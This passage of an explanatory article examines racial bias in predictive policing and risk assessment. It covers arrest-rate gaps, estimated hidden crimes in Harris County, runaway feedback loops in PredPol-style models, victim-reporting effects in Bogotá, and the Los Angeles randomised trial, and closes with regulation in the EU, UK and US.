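| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Differences between places explain much of the gap. For simple assault, the arrest rate was 26% in Memphis, where 89% of recorded offenders were Black, and 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% of recorded offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for about half of the Tennessee offences with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan, where the arrest rate was 20% in the city and 43% in the rest of the state. Some of the gap remained within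 many police agencies.

A model trained on rearrest in Tennessee could therefore rate people in Memphis as about half as risky as people in Nashville who committed the same assaults. For robbery and assault, the error would tend to make Black offenders look safer than white offenders who behaved the same way. This is the reverse of the usual concern about drug arrests, so we cannot assume that arrest data always exaggerate offending by Black people.

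Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records contain no details about cooperation, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart. The role of race also remained unclear after a regression, because its estimated effect changed size and sometimes direction depending on which crimes the researchers included.

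The data also exclude crimes that nobody reported, so the true arrest rates are probably lower than those in the table. Most Hispanic people are recorded as white. Some agencies may leave out incidents that didn't end in arrest, which would create false differences between places.

### Comparing risk scores by arrest and by offence

Courts use risk assessment tools to help make decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. These tools rely heavily on past arrests or convictions. If police catch one group more often for the same behaviour, two people from different groups with equal arrest records may have behaved quite differently, and comparing them can hide bias.

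Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure what such a comparison hides. They calculated four scores for 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment, one from a Virginia tool and one from a tool used in England and Wales. They compared Black and white people matched on sex, approximate age and arrests for each type of offence.

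They then estimated how many crimes each group had committed by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate:

crimes = arrests / arrest rate

If police made 50 arrests in a group for a type of crime with a 5% arrest rate, the estimate would be 1,000 crimes, of which 950 had not led to an arrest. The arrest rates came from national surveys in which people reported their own drug and drunk-driving offences and arrests, and victims reported violent and property crimes. Zilka and colleagues assigned the hidden crimes at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests, and then matched everyone again on total crimes.

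| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest (Public Safety Assessment) | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| New violent arrest (Public Safety Assessment) | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| English and Welsh tool | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The points are percentages of each score's full range. The larger gaps don't contradict the findings on violent crime, because these records also include drug offences and drunk driving, for which the surveys show higher arrest rates for Black men than for white men. The researchers think these offences explain why the gap was larger for the general arrest score than for the violent one.

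The increase was fairly stable when the researchers changed how many hidden crimes they assigned and how closely those crimes followed past arrests. For Hispanic people, the results changed too much to support a conclusion. The researchers also applied national average arrest rates to one county, although these rates vary widely between places. They tested a larger racial difference in arrest rates but never tested equal rates, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the method itself. The arrest-matched gaps of 0.5 to 2.8 points were measured, but the gaps of 4.5 to 10.7 points are estimates that depend on the simulation.

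### When predictions direct patrols

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Place-based systems typically divide a city into small squares and send officers to those with the highest predicted risk. PredPol, an American company, published an algorithm that borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. Its predicted crime rate for area r at time t is:

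λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ_i θω · e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and each past incident, at time t_i, temporarily raises the prediction. The number θ sets the size of this increase, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula doesn't include race, but it treats recorded incidents as a complete and accurate list of crimes.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied this algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They combined a national health survey with a simulated population to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. Given Oakland's police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black people for patrols at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug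 use was about the same.

Lum and Isaac then let the patrols affect the data. They assumed that targeted patrols would find 20% more crime and added those crimes to the records each day. The algorithm's predictions became more and more concentrated on the areas it had already selected.

The study used real arrest records but simulated the patrols and the extra 20%. The Markup (2021) points out that it used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and PredPol says it doesn't use drug offences or arrests. Another objection is that people may not use or buy drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback would occur even if the map of drug use were wrong. This is true of the simulation, but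 only because it assumes that more patrols lead to more recorded crime.

### How fast does the feedback run away?

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the cycle with a simple mathematical model. An urn contains balls marked A or B, for two areas. Each day, the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball with the same letter. When there are n_A and n_B balls, and the chances of finding a crime are λ_A and λ_B, the probability that the next added ball is an A is:

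n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The more often the officer goes to an area, the more balls that area gains. If a visit has a 10% chance of adding a ball in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols sent to B eventually approaches 100%. If the chances are equal, the final split depends on the starting records and luck. When each area starts with one ball, every long-run split is equally likely.

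This can take a very long time, though. Apart from random variation, B's records grow as the 1.1 power of A's. If the areas start level, the total number of records must grow about 1,500-fold before B gets twice as many patrols as A. A model that discards old data would shift patrols faster. The ratio of B's patrols to A's would rise by about 10% each time the data turned over, so doubling it would still take about seven turnovers. Larger differences in crime speed this up. In simulations based on Oakland, where one area had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and another 2.82, a version that discarded 1% of its records daily was sending nearly all patrols to the area with more incidents within 1,000 days.

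Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback because police learn of them wherever officers are. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, rather than its fair share of 52.4%. The busier of the two Oakland areas would get 59.9% rather than its fair share of 56.7%. These distortions are far smaller than when officers' discoveries are the only data.

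Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the prediction software unchanged. The department discards a larger share of the crimes officers discover in areas they visit more often. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each day spent in either of two areas, and spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, it has about nine from each, matching the areas' equal crime rates. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this correction kept patrols close to the correct split, although the predictions were still noisy.

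The correction removes the effect of where police went, but not of what they notice there. If officers make arrests in one area for behaviour they ignore in another, the retained records will still be biased. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail if discoveries or reports don't follow true crime rates.

### Are victims' reports a better label?

Many companies train their systems on crimes that victims report, which avoids much of the feedback from arrests. But victims don't report every crime, and the share they report varies from place to place. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of the year, and 13% to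 33% of victims had told the police.

The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates, then removed the crimes that victims wouldn't have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining reports. On each of 189 test days, it chose 50 one-kilometre-wide squares as hot spots. The researchers repeated this 50 times and compared the chosen squares with those that had the highest true crime rates.

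In Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, the model predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126.1%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed about 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. The simulation had no feedback, because its patrols did not affect crime or reporting.

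Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model often still chose the wrong squares. Suppose victims report 13% of crimes, and two squares have four crimes each. The police have a 57% chance of hearing about none of the crimes in a given square, and dividing zero by 13% still gives zero. If the other square has one report, the correction raises its count to almost eight. Correcting individual squares would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

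It is hard to guess which neighbourhoods this would disadvantage in the United States. Akpinar and colleagues cite national figures from 2018 in which victims reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. They also cite research in which victims were most likely to report an assault when both victim and offender were Black, so reporting isn't necessarily lowest in Black neighbourhoods.

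*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found that results also depend on the type of crime and the algorithm. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most simulations. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hot-spot policing, but in most scenarios its bias grew faster. A short trial could therefore make a system look fairer than it would be after years of use.

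### What happened in the Los Angeles trial?

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines a randomised trial for racial bias. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm selected the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the others. The officers didn't know which method had been used. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not arrests.

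| Inside the target boxes | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests of Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Arrests of Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| Arrests of white people | 20 | 32 |
| All three groups | 169 | 326 |
| Reported crimes | 1,699 | 3,672 |

(The arrest counts for one division are adjusted to allow for its smaller number of days with the algorithm.)

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm was used, but so did reported crimes, because the algorithm was better at identifying places with crime. Arrests across the three divisions hardly changed. The racial mix of arrests didn't differ significantly, either in the boxes (p = 0.40) or across the divisions (p = 0.70).

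There were too few arrests in the boxes to rule out a sizeable difference. Black people accounted for 49% of these arrests with the analysts' maps and 56% with the algorithm's. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, the shares were 70% and 76%. The odds that an arrested person was Black were about 1.4 times as high with the algorithm, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 2.3, so the results are compatible with both no added bias and a doubling of the odds.

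The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who used many of the same police records. If both were biased in choosing places, the comparison wouldn't detect it. The researchers also didn't count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. In the published version, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company. They conclude only that this system, which used reported property crime, didn't add bias to arrests, and they are more pessimistic about systems that use arrests or personal information.

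The trial couldn't test for runaway feedback, because arrests never entered the algorithm's data. The evidence for each step of the cycle is therefore uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Arrests capture a larger share of crime in some places than in others | Observed in police records (Fogliato and colleagues) |
| Predictions change which places police target | Observed in Los Angeles (Brantingham and colleagues) |
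| Police make more arrests in the places an algorithm selects | Observed in Los Angeles, but in line with the higher crime there |
| Those arrests distort later predictions | Simulated (Lum and Isaac; Ensign and colleagues) |

More patrols don't always produce more arrests. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. If patrols mainly deter crime, they could reduce recorded incidents in a targeted area, and the feedback would weaken or even reverse.

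The effect on crime in Los Angeles is also less certain than some official summaries suggest. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, describes a 7.4% fall in crime compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. According to Brantingham and colleagues, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

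### Use and regulation

The law increasingly distinguishes between predictions about people and predictions about places. Chicago police were using predictions about people in 2013, when they had a "heat list" of about 400 people whom an analysis of arrests and locations had linked to future violence. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover systems that only rank places, so the Act wouldn't prevent the errors in the Bogotá simulation.

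The United Kingdom is expanding place-based prediction. In August 2025, its government announced funding for an AI-based map of where crime is likely to happen in England and Wales, with a target date of 2030. In the United States, rules differ between states and cities. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, while other places leave the decision to their police departments.
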